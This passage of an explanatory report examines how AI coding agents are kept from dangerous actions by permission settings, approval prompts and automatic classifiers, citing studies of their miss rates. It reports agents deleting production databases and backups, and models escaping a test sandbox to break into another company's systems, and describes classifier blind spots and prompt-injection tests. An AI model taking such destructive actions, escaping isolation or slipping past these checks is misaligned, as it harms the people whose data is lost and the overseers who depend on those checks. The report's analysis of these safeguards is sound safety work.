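# AI systems kept from dangerous actions by a single permission setting

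## What does it mean to be one setting away from a dangerous action?

A permission switch is a setting, rule or policy that, if changed, is enough by itself to let an AI system take an action it is already able to take. Software firms rely on such switches to keep AI coding tools from deleting live data, developers of language models rely on them to control which customers may get help with hacking or virology, and armed forces rely on them in rules about human control of weapons. For most of the history of AI, people were safe from a given harm simply because no system was capable of causing it. A system behind a permission switch is capable of causing the harm, so people are safe only as long as nobody changes the switch.

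Claude Code, a coding tool made by the AI company Anthropic, might look after a website and hold the password to its production database, the live one that visitors use. In the Manual setting, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Before running a command that would delete the database, it shows the command on the screen and waits for an answer. In the bypassPermissions setting, the same command runs at once, although rules that forbid a command outright still hold and a few drastic commands still bring up a question. The operator switches to this setting by typing one extra option when starting the program, and the model, password and command stay the same.

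Something close to this happened to Alexey Grigorev, founder of the data-engineering community DataTalks.Club, who described it in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. Grigorev was using Claude on a new laptop, with approvals switched off, to add a second site to an existing cloud account. Claude was working through Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud machines and keeps a record of what it has built. That record was still on the old laptop, so Terraform planned a hundred new items where Grigorev expected five or six, and began building them before Grigorev had taken in the number. Grigorev stopped it and told Claude to delete only the new items. Then the old record arrived, and Claude unpacked it into the working folder, so Terraform's record now described the real site. Claude proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything listed in the record.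 Grigorev had not noticed the swap and thought the proposal sensible. The command deleted the database and its automatic backups.

The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) reasonably classifies the case as one of insufficient safeguards, but the approval setting explains only part of it. An approval prompt would have delayed the hundred unwanted items. It probably wouldn't have saved the database, because Grigorev saw the destroy command and let it go ahead. Amazon, which hosted the database, had kept a hidden copy and restored it about a day later.

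### Where the switch sits

An agent is an AI model that acts through software tools over many steps. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* describes it as a loop in which a program calls the model, carries out the model's request, feeds back the result and calls the model again. This program is called the harness. In Anthropic's glossary, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. The model only produces text. Some of that text consists of tool calls, which are requests to run a command, edit a file, open a page or use another service. The harness checks each request against the permission rules, then runs it, refuses it or asks a person.

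So the model never accesses the database directly, and the approval setting is a line in the harness's configuration. Changing that line doesn't alter what the model has learned. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* lists four parts of an agent (the model, the harness, the tools, and the environment it runs in) and treats each as a source of capability and a possible point of oversight. Public debate mostly concerns the model, but a permission switch usually belongs to one of the other three parts.

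### From hardware overhang to capability overhang

A system's capability overhang is the gap between what it can do and what people currently allow it or use it to do. The term has had several meanings, which are easy to confuse.

The idea of an overhang began with computers, and Nick Bostrom used the term "hardware overhang" in his book *Superintelligence*. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines it as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software. Thousands of copies of the first such system would then exist almost immediately. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* describes a similar situation, in which new algorithms suddenly make far better use of existing computing power.

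By 2023 "overhang" had come to describe skills rather than machines. Jack Clark, a writer on AI policy and a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that GPT-4 "has a capability overhang" (quoted in Willison, 2023). He meant that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew everything the model could do at its release, so nobody knew the full range of its misuses. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) uses the phrase for an economic gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people and businesses get from them. The Global Governance Institute's *The Capability Overhang* (2026) likewise concerns slow adoption.

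For permission switches, the relevant sense of "one setting away" is closest to what Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) calls a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of unbroken work in Claude Code (the top one in a thousand) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. If ability alone had set the limit, the length should have jumped when new models came out, but it grew smoothly. This suggests that users were giving models autonomy they could already handle.

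In all these uses, something builds up behind an obstacle, and removing the obstacle releases all of it. They differ in whether that release is considered good. OpenAI treats the overhang as waste that society should work to reduce. But when the unused ability is deleting a hospital's records, part of the overhang is deliberate.

### What it takes to remove a barrier

A barrier is anything that stops a dangerous action from being completed. The most useful way to sort barriers is by what it takes to remove them.

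| Barrier | Who can remove it | How fast | Can anyone undo the removal? | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing ability | The developer, by training a stronger model; sometimes a user, by adding tools | Usually months | Hardly | Only if somebody tests for it |
| Missing access (no credential, no network route) | An administrator; sometimes the system itself, through a security flaw | Minutes | Yes, though copied data stays copied | Yes, if somebody reads the logs |
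| A setting in the harness | Whoever runs the agent, unless the organisation has locked the setting | Seconds | Yes, for later actions only | The user can see it; the employer may not |
| A trained refusal | A user with a jailbreak, an input that gets round the training; anyone who can retrain a downloaded model | One message, or one training run | On the developer's own servers, yes; in downloaded copies, no | Perhaps on a hosted service; not on a private computer |
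| A written policy or contract | The people with authority to change it | A signature, after however much argument | Yes, by another signature | Only if the change is public or a party objects |

A missing ability is the strongest of these barriers while it lasts, but once a model gains the ability, the barrier is hard to restore. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) say it would be ideal to delete a dangerous capability from a model altogether, but that this "has so far remained elusive technically". A developer whose model has learned to break into networks must therefore rely on the other barriers in the table. Overhang in Clark's older sense is also a problem here, because an ability that nobody has tested for can be mistaken for a missing one.

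Lack of access is usually a stronger barrier than a setting, because a program without a password cannot use one however it is configured. The barrier is less reliable for a system with strong hacking skills, which may be able to gain access it was not given. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recounts a case that OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, in which models undergoing a cybersecurity test found a previously unknown flaw in their isolated environment, got onto the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. No administrator had opened a route for them.

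People often change settings in the harness for ordinary reasons, such as getting used to the tool. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

The phrase "one setting away" still distinguishes some AI systems from others, even though every barrier in the table can be removed by somebody. The barriers differ in how many people could remove them, how long it would take, and how much else would have to happen as well. A government can repeal its weapons policy, and a developer can train a stronger model, but training a model takes a large organisation and enough time for people to reconsider. A user who is annoyed by permission prompts can change the permission mode alone, in the middle of a task.

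### Three chances, multiplied

The difference between an unable system and a restrained one is easier to see in a small formula:

**chance of harm = chance of an attempt × chance that the barrier is open or fails × chance that the system then succeeds**

Each chance is conditional on the earlier events having happened. The second is the chance that the barrier lets this particular attempt through, and the third is the chance that the attempt succeeds after getting through.

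An AI system can attempt a dangerous action without bad intent. Shah and colleagues distinguish misuse, where the user wants the harm, from misalignment, where the system knowingly acts against its developer's wishes, and from mistakes, where the system does not know that harm will follow. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports a mistake of this kind from July 2026, in which a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a live database and let it run commands without asking for approval. The agent ran a command for comparing database layouts, which needs a scratch database that it can empty first, but specified the live database instead. The command reset all 22 tables. An approval prompt might not have helped much, since the command was called `migrate diff` and looked like a comparison.

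A hypothetical example shows how the factors trade off. Suppose an agent carries out 10,000 tasks and tries to delete a database it should not in one of every thousand, or ten times in total. If a person checking each command misses one bad command in ten, and a deletion that gets through works 95% of the time, the expected loss is about one database. With approvals off, every attempt gets through, and the expected loss rises to 9.5 databases. If a less competent agent made the same ten attempts with approvals off, but its deletions worked only 1% of the time, the expected loss would be 0.1 databases, which is lower than for the competent agent with approvals on.

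This is why missing ability and a permission switch should be treated differently even when both are working. Missing ability keeps the last factor small whatever the settings are, while a permission switch leaves it near one. Biology still offers examples of a small last factor. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Yet a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on completing the multistage work. Materials and laboratory skill were still in short supply, and deleting a database requires neither.

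The formula gives the chance that a dangerous action goes through, but not how bad the result would be. Grigorev's hidden backup changed how bad the result was without changing that chance. The factors also can't always be changed one at a time. Better hacking skills raise the chance of success, and in the OpenAI case they also opened the barrier. Likewise, an attacker who can choose when to act will choose a time when approvals are off.

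### What a safety case would have to say

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Shah and colleagues describe two kinds for misuse. In an inability argument, the developer uses tests of dangerous capabilities to show that the system cannot do the harmful thing even if it tries. If the system can do it, the developer needs the second kind, which relies on stress tests of the safeguards meant to prevent it.

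In ordinary speech, "can't" covers both inability and lack of permission. "The agent can't delete the production database" may mean that it wouldn't know how, that it has no password, or that it would have to ask first. Only the first is an inability argument about the model. The last describes a setting, and is true only until someone changes that setting. Judging how large a reduction in risk a safety case should claim for the setting is harder than checking whether it works today.

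Thin barriers have a lot in their favor. They take one click to operate, and they mostly have to stop mistakes rather than deliberate attempts to get around them. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's customers, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. These figures are rough because Claude labelled the calls without seeing everything the customers had built. Still, if irreversible actions are anywhere near that rare, asking a person about each one adds protection for little effort. Shah and colleagues expect standard engineering practice to greatly reduce AI mistakes, for the same reason it reduces human ones.

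Switching off approvals immediately exposes nearly everything the agent can reach, whereas losing one password exposes one system. People also supervise less when the work is harder. The same Anthropic study found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Even when approvals stay on, they become less effective as people stop looking closely at what they approve. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) describes this problem and reports that users accept 93% of prompts. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't measure the share of dangerous actions that get through, but it does suggest that each prompt receives little attention.

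Anthropic's data partly address this worry. Experienced users approve more automatically, but they also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns against 5% for newcomers, which looks like a move from checking every step to watching the work and stepping in. That can be a sensible way to supervise an agent whose errors take a while to do damage, but it is no use against a fast deletion. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted in April 2026 by the founder of a software company under the name lifeof_jer, describes a coding agent that took nine seconds to erase the firm's production database and its volume-level backups with a single request to the hosting provider.

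## How do agent permission systems work, and how often do they stop a dangerous action?

Nobody can step in within nine seconds, so a deletion that fast has to be stopped before the command runs. In a coding agent, the permission system does this. It is the part of the harness that decides how to handle each tool call. In published tests, these systems let through anywhere from under 1% to over 90% of dangerous actions. Much of that spread comes from differences in what each test counted as dangerous and in how much information the permission check had about what the user had allowed.

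### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a developer tells Claude Code to clean up some old branches. A branch is a separate line of work on the same code, and teams usually keep a copy on a shared server. Claude reads the list of branches and issues a tool call, `git push origin --delete old-login`, which would delete one of them from the server. The harness has received this command as text but has not run it.

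The harness first compares the call with any rules the user or employer has written. A deny rule blocks a matching call in every mode, an ask rule makes the harness ask a person, and an allow rule usually lets the call run. If no rule matches, the outcome depends on the permission mode. The table, based on Anthropic's documentation, compares the branch deletion with an ordinary edit to a file in the project folder.

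| Permission mode | Deleting a branch on the server | Editing a file in the project |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Asks a person | Asks a person |
| acceptEdits | Asks a person | Runs |
| plan | Goes to the classifier, or to a person if auto mode is unavailable | Waits until a person approves the plan |
| auto | Goes to the classifier | Runs |
| dontAsk | Blocked | Blocked |
| bypassPermissions | Runs | Runs |

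If the call passes the checks, the harness sends the command to the operating system, which runs it with the developer's own rights. Claude Code also has an optional sandbox for shell commands (typed commands like this one), which is separate from the permission modes and works alongside them. Unless someone has turned it on, the harness performs every check in the table, and the operating system runs whatever the harness allows.

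### The same call in Codex and Qwen Code

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relies more on the operating system. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox mode, which limits what a command can reach, from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must ask for permission. By default, the operating system lets commands write only inside the project folder and some temporary folders, and blocks network access. The branch deletion needs the network, so it would fail inside the sandbox even if no approval rule covered it. The approval policy would matter only when Codex tried to run the command outside the sandbox, which requires permission.

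Requests to cross the sandbox boundary normally go to a person, but users can send them instead to a reviewer, a second Codex agent described in OpenAI's *Auto-review*. The reviewer handles only these requests, so it never examines what happens inside the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the proportions with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720.

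The sandbox is the main protection for those 9,280 actions. It keeps most mistakes inside the project folder, but a command that deletes the wrong files there can run without review. Claude Code's auto mode would send the same command to its classifier. Codex also has an option that removes both the sandbox and the approvals, so the operating-system limits also depend on a permission setting.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the automatic mode of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, sends every shell command to a second model, which decides in two stages. Like Claude Code's classifier, that model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tools' outputs. The Codex reviewer also reads shortened tool outputs and can look things up without changing anything.

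### How auto mode decides

On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users who had already set a different default kept it. For many users, a classifier now checks actions that a person used to check.

While a session is in auto mode, the harness suspends allow rules broad enough to let almost anything run, such as one that approves every Python command. Narrow rules stay in force. Read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder run immediately. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and the creation of subagents (helper agents that do part of a task for Claude).

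The classifier receives the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls, and a file of standing instructions for the project. The harness removes Claude's explanations of its actions and everything the tools returned. Anthropic's first reason is that an agent might otherwise argue the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed. Its second is that web pages and files can contain planted instructions meant to hijack an agent, an attack known as prompt injection. These instructions cannot directly influence a classifier that never reads them.

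Because the classifier doesn't receive tool results, it often can't determine where a target came from. If a user asks Claude to cancel "my job" and Claude then cancels job abc123, the classifier can't check whose job that was.

The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags a call, it reviews the same material again and reasons before deciding. On calls from Anthropic's own staff, the quick decision alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, about twenty times the 0.4% blocked with the second review. But the second review also raised the miss rate on real dangerous actions from 6.6% to 17%.

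By default, the classifier blocks more than twenty kinds of action, and Anthropic has kept adding to the list. It includes overwriting shared code history, mass deletion in cloud storage, changes to a production database's structure, and `terraform destroy`, the command that deleted Grigorev's website. Auto mode might still have allowed that command, because a user's clear request can override most of these blocks and Grigorev had agreed to the proposal.

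Users can also set limits in conversation. If someone writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the limit. But the harness doesn't save the limit as a rule. In a long session, the harness may summarise older messages to save space, and the summary can omit the limit. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule for any limit that must stay in force.

Edits to project files skip the classifier because checking each one would slow down ordinary programming, and because version control, which records every change to a codebase, lets people review edits later. Sensitive files, including Claude Code's own configuration, are exceptions, since otherwise an agent could alter its own permission settings with an ordinary edit. This reasoning is sound for source code but weaker when a file in the project folder controls something live, such as a list of running jobs, because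 a change may do damage before anyone reviews it.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the refusal with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. After 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the harness goes back to asking a person for approval. Auto mode resumes once that person approves an action. The limit exists because every retry is another chance to get through. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, there would be a 43% chance that at least one of three attempts passed. Real retries are probably less independent, since a classifier that has blocked one version of a command will tend to block the next.

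Some sessions run in the background with nobody to ask for permission. Anthropic's engineering article on auto mode says the program stops in that case, but the current documentation says the blocked action doesn't run and Claude continues the task. Codex is stricter and ends the agent's turn after 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews.

### How closely people read the prompts

Anthropic made auto mode the default partly because of an experiment with human reviewers. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew they were in a coding study but were not told which behavior it measured. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

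Testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only 6 that auto mode allowed. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people.

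With this many testers, chance alone could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The test conditions are a bigger source of doubt. The testers were not working on their own code and would have lost nothing if it were deleted, which probably made them careless. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated, and the command was meant to be obviously dangerous. Real dangerous commands tend to look like part of the job, as Grigorev's did. An obviously dangerous command is also easy to catch for a classifier that compares each action with what the user asked for, so the 89% may overstate how well auto mode performs by more than the 13.6% overstates how well people do. Anthropic paid for the study, published it, and sells the product that performed better.

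*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work and explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the agent's instructions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Developers who knew about security incidents did this more often, but the survey can't show whether one caused the other, and heavy users may simply hear about more incidents.

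This is usually called approval fatigue. Anthropic's figure for the share of prompts that users accept had risen from 93% to 97% by August. By contrast, Anthropic says users reject 39% of the plans that Claude sometimes presents for approval before starting work.

The contrast suggests that users will read and push back when the question comes rarely and concerns something they care about. It is weaker evidence than the experiment, because most prompts are harmless anyway and people reject plans for many reasons besides danger, such as preferring another design. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar drift in code review. As reviewers gained experience, they approved more of the agents' work and commented on it less. Their approval of human-written code fell over the same period, so they weren't becoming more lenient in general. However, the agents may also have improved, and the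 paper calls its evidence for habituation suggestive.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions are closer to ordinary use than the experiment, but users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. Another limitation is that a model graded the sessions.

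### What 52 cases and 72 scenarios can show

The 17% miss rate comes from Anthropic's first published tests, in March 2026. These used 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted, and the classifier missed about nine. If the 52 were a random sample of such cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anywhere in that range, the classifier stops most actions of this kind but misses far too many to be a guarantee. Separate rates for, say, deletions and leaked passwords would be unreliable because each would rest on a handful of cases.

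The sample wasn't random, either. A case entered the set only if an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing. Anthropic also used the set to tune the quick first decision and to choose what the classifier should read, and a system usually does somewhat better on cases that shaped its design than on new ones.

The false-alarm rate is much more precise. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls, or about 40, and sampling error could move that rate by only about a tenth of a percentage point. But the rate measures how often auto mode blocks safe actions, so a classifier that approved everything would have a false-alarm rate of zero. In another test, the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out of the company.

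Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate then fell from 12% to 7%. That figure includes attacks Anthropic had studied, so a better test is Apollo's separate set of attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. On those, the new classifier caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic warns that the 7% is not a miss rate for ordinary work, since the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

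Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, built 72 prompt-injection scenarios and ran each ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with its automatic reviewer.

How much does zero out of 720 rule out? If all 720 attempts were independent, the true success rate would very probably be below 0.4%. But ten runs of one attack mostly measure how reliably that attack works, and reveal little about a different one. The safer number to use is 72. If 4% of all such scenarios could beat the system reliably, a random sample of 72 would still contain none of them about one time in twenty:

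**0.96⁷² ≈ 0.05**

So, given this result, attacks could still work in up to one in 25 scenarios of this type. The attacks were also fixed in advance, but a real attacker can keep trying until something works. Trajectory Labs had optimised them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

The same test also provides little evidence about how well the classifier works. With approvals switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded an average of 0.09% of the time, less than one attack in 720. The models ignored nearly all the planted instructions, which left auto mode almost nothing to stop. That is good news for users, but it is evidence about the chance of an attempt, the first factor in the formula for harm, and hardly any about the second, the chance that the barrier fails. Simon Willison, a developer and writer who has long warned about such attacks, asked for more independent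 confirmation of the result and wrote that he would "dearly like to be proved wrong" (Willison, 2026).

### An independent test with an 81% miss rate

The first independent evaluation had much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), from universities in Hong Kong and Zurich, gave Claude Code 128 routine maintenance requests to cancel jobs on a computing cluster, restart services, or delete old files and branches. Some requests gave the exact name of one job, while others mentioned only "the stale jobs" in a range of ticket numbers. For each request, the researchers decided in advance which items Claude could change and which it had to leave alone. The forbidden items closely resembled the permitted ones, for example a colleague's job under the same ticket number.

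Claude attempted 253 changes, of which 142 touched something off limits. Auto mode let 115 of these through, a miss rate of 81%, partly because Claude made 51 of the forbidden changes by editing a file in the project folder, and auto mode's classifier never received those edits. This happened mostly in the file-cleanup tasks, where the usual command was often unavailable and Claude changed the underlying record directly. Ji and colleagues stress that Claude was using the nearest available tool and was not trying to avoid the check. How often this happens elsewhere will depend on how many teams keep live records in their project folders.

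Even without those edits, the classifier allowed 70% of the forbidden actions that reached it (64 of 91). It also blocked 32% of the permitted actions (22 of 69), though this count is slightly inflated because Claude sometimes retried blocked restarts one at a time. On these tasks, the classifier therefore blocked permitted actions about as often as forbidden ones. Auto mode raised the share of tasks that Claude completed safely from 29.7%, with approvals off, to 32.8%.

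### Why the miss rates differ so much

Yang and colleagues repeated the 128 tasks in late 2026 with newer versions of three agents. The table shows their results beside the earlier ones.

| Check | What it had to stop | Share missed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at the prompt | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 86% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code's classifier | The same 1,053 commands | 11% | Anthropic |
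| Claude Code's classifier | 52 real cases of overreach | 17% | Anthropic |
| Codex's reviewer | Artificial cases of overreach | 10% | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Claude Code's auto mode, including skipped edits | 142 forbidden changes in ambiguous tasks | 81% | Ji and colleagues |
| Claude Code's classifier | 24 forbidden actions, same tasks | 54% | Yang and colleagues |
| Codex's reviewer | 84 forbidden actions, same tasks | 93% | Yang and colleagues |
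| Qwen Code's classifier | 35 forbidden actions, same tasks | 80% | Yang and colleagues |

The companies selling the products report lower miss rates for their classifiers than academics do. Ji and colleagues say their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17% miss rate. Anthropic collected accidents from ordinary work, while the academics built tasks on the line between permitted and forbidden, and a classifier can do well on the first kind of test but badly on the second. The companies' interest in the results is still a good reason to want outside tests.

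Yang and colleagues then found a more specific explanation, which was that 132 of the 143 forbidden actions in their tests broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tools' output. For instance, a user asked the agent to delete old files in a certain range without mentioning that a colleague's files should stay. That restriction was in the answer key, but the agent and the classifier had no way of knowing it. When the researchers added one sentence stating the missing rule and resubmitted the same actions, Claude Code's miss rate on all 24 fell from 67% to 8%, Qwen Code's from 80% to 20%, and Codex's from 92% to between 20% and 26%. Wrongly blocked actions also became rarer.

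(The starting figures differ from those in the table because the classifiers don't always give the same answer twice. Claude Code's classifier judged the same 24 actions three times under the original requests and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. A person who inspected it once could come away with a miss rate of 42% or of 67%.)

The vagueness of the requests only partly excuses the classifiers. Anthropic says the classifier should treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. If a user says "cancel my job", for example, it should block Claude's best guess at which job to cancel, since that job might belong to someone else. By that standard a vague request is a reason to block, but auto mode failed to apply the standard in most of these cases. The misses in Anthropic's own data have a similar cause. In most of those it examined, the classifier had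 detected the danger but treated an earlier remark as permission when the remark didn't cover the action. The same weakness seems to occur in ordinary work, but less often than in the stress test.

Using a stronger model as the classifier didn't solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues gave Codex and Qwen Code a more capable classifier from the same company, the miss rates did not fall. Replacing Claude Sonnet 5 with Claude Opus 5.5 cut Claude Code's misses from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because Opus 5.5 declined all requests for a second look, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no answer. On a separate set of 224 harmless actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

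Letting the classifier read tool outputs reduced its miss rate only when the rule was stated. Across ten model settings, the average miss rate under the original requests was 58% without tool outputs and 62% with them. With the rule stated, tool outputs lowered it from 9% to 2%. Anthropic had found that tool outputs made its classifier worse on the 52 cases. These results suggest that this may not hold everywhere, because information that a job belongs to a colleague helps a classifier only if it has also been given the rule that colleagues' jobs are off limits.

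It is also unclear what counts as a miss for Codex, because its policy requires clear authorisation only for high-risk actions and can let low-risk and medium-risk ones proceed without it. After Yang and colleagues stated the rules, the reviewer rated 46 forbidden actions as high-risk and poorly authorised, and blocked them all. It rated another 30 as medium-risk and poorly authorised, and approved 16 of them. OpenAI might reasonably reply that restarting the wrong test service is a nuisance rather than a disaster. If so, OpenAI's 93% and Anthropic's 17% measure different failures, and neither is the probability of missing a catastrophe.

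Both the agents and the checks changed between the two studies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent 91 forbidden actions to the classifier in the first study, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 sent only 24 in the second, though differences in the test set-up may explain some of the drop. In the second study, 13 of Claude Code's 128 tasks ended with a forbidden change, compared with 24 for Qwen Code and 54 for Codex. When the researchers ran all the tasks again with the rules written into the requests, none of the three agents attempted a forbidden action. These results suggest that telling an agent what is off limits prevents more forbidden actions than any change to the classifier, at least for agents that are trying to follow instructions. However, the researchers took the added rules from the answer key, so the rules were correct and complete, while users will leave things out.

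The expected loss depends heavily on the miss rate. In the earlier hypothetical, an agent attempts ten bad deletions, each 95% likely to work if it gets through. With a person who missed one in ten, the expected loss was about one database. With a reviewer as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, it would be 8.2, not much better than the 9.5 expected with approvals off. A classifier that misses 17% would reduce the loss to 1.6, and one that misses 81% would reduce it only to 7.7. The loss would be closer to 1.6 if the deletions were plainly outside the request, and closer to 7.7 if they depended on a distinction the user never spelled out. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves. That advice is consistent with its experiment only if those people read more carefully than the testers did. They may, because a handful of important decisions is easier to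 read than the fiftieth prompt of a session.

### Commands that look harmless

Even a clear rule and an attentive reviewer may not help if the danger isn't visible in the command. For example, `make clean && make` is a standard way to clear out temporary files and rebuild a program, but a file in the project determines what it deletes. If that file is badly written, the same command could delete the source code.

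Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 tasks in which an ordinary request led the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task also had a harmless version, with the same request and command but a safe tool. Under auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The researchers then replaced the classifier with their own system, Caper, which runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace, gives a model a short report of the changes, and undoes them all if the model rejects them. The share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell to 6.9%, and Caper blocked only 2% of the harmless versions.

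The researchers used models from other companies as both the agent and the classifier, so the 62.7% reflects the design of auto mode more than the quality of Anthropic's models. They also wrote the test and built the system that scored best on it. The advantage was smaller on 682 tasks from another team's benchmark, where the danger was more often visible. Harm occurred in 14.8% of those tasks under auto mode and 10.0% with Caper. Both figures still support the same explanation, because the two set-ups used the same agent and checking model but differed in whether the checking model was given information about what the command had actually done.

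A trial run can only undo what happens inside the copy, so Caper cuts off the network while the command runs. For the nine-second deletion, Caper's report would have shown an attempt to contact the hosting provider but not the loss of the database.

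## How do the settings get changed, and by whom?

A classifier or a trial run protects only the sessions in which somebody has left it switched on. As of June 2026, according to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, where no person approves the commands and no classifier reads them. That share limits what a better classifier can achieve. Suppose dangerous actions were spread evenly over all sessions, and the other 75% ran under a classifier with a 17% miss rate. About 38% of the dangerous actions would get through:

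**0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.17 ≈ 0.38**

With a perfect classifier, 25% of dangerous actions would still get through. Real ones are probably not spread so evenly. Some people use bypass mode on throwaway machines where an agent can do little damage, and Anthropic's figure doesn't separate them from people who use it on a laptop that holds working passwords.

### Rules that allow everything

Users can also switch off most of the checks without entering bypass mode. Among active command-line users of Claude Code, 49.5% had written their own allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and that another 43% had a rule for an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. For example, `Bash(python:*)` allows every command that starts with `python`.

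Although the Python rule names a single program, it allows a wide range of actions, because a Python program can delete files, send data over the network or start any other command on the machine. Suppose a user adds the rule so that Claude Code will stop asking before each test run. If Claude later writes a script that deletes a branch from the shared server, the command to run it starts with `python` and matches the rule, so the harness runs it without asking. The deletion might be a single line in a long script that mostly does something else. Rules for Node and Ruby, two other languages, have the same effect, as do rules for commands that run scripts defined in a project's own files.

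The 5% and the 43% are most naturally read as shares of all command-line users, in which case nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that allows almost anything. If they are shares of only the users who wrote rules, about half wrote such a rule. Either way, the share writing such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. The broad rules that auto mode suspends stay in the settings file and apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

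Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure includes both people who once told the harness to stop asking about a command that lists files and people who always work with approvals off. It is therefore better evidence of how many people found the prompts tiresome than of how many work unprotected.

Willison (2025) posted an account by a programmer who liked to give coding agents "more and more permissions and freedom" to see how productive they could become. One agent, given access to live systems on Google Cloud, promptly wiped the password of a production database and locked the network. The programmer knew this was a gamble and said they had not yet given the agents access to a bank account.

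Someone other than the user may choose the setting. According to Anthropic's documentation, a starting mode can apply to one session, a machine, a project or a whole organisation, and a project's setting overrides the user's own. A developer who opens a colleague's project may therefore start in a mode that someone else chose. An employer can also fix the setting centrally. In *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, Soldani (2026) compares written instructions, permission rules, sandboxes and centrally managed policies, and concludes that the managed policy is the only one of these that the user cannot unset.

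### When the vendor changes the default

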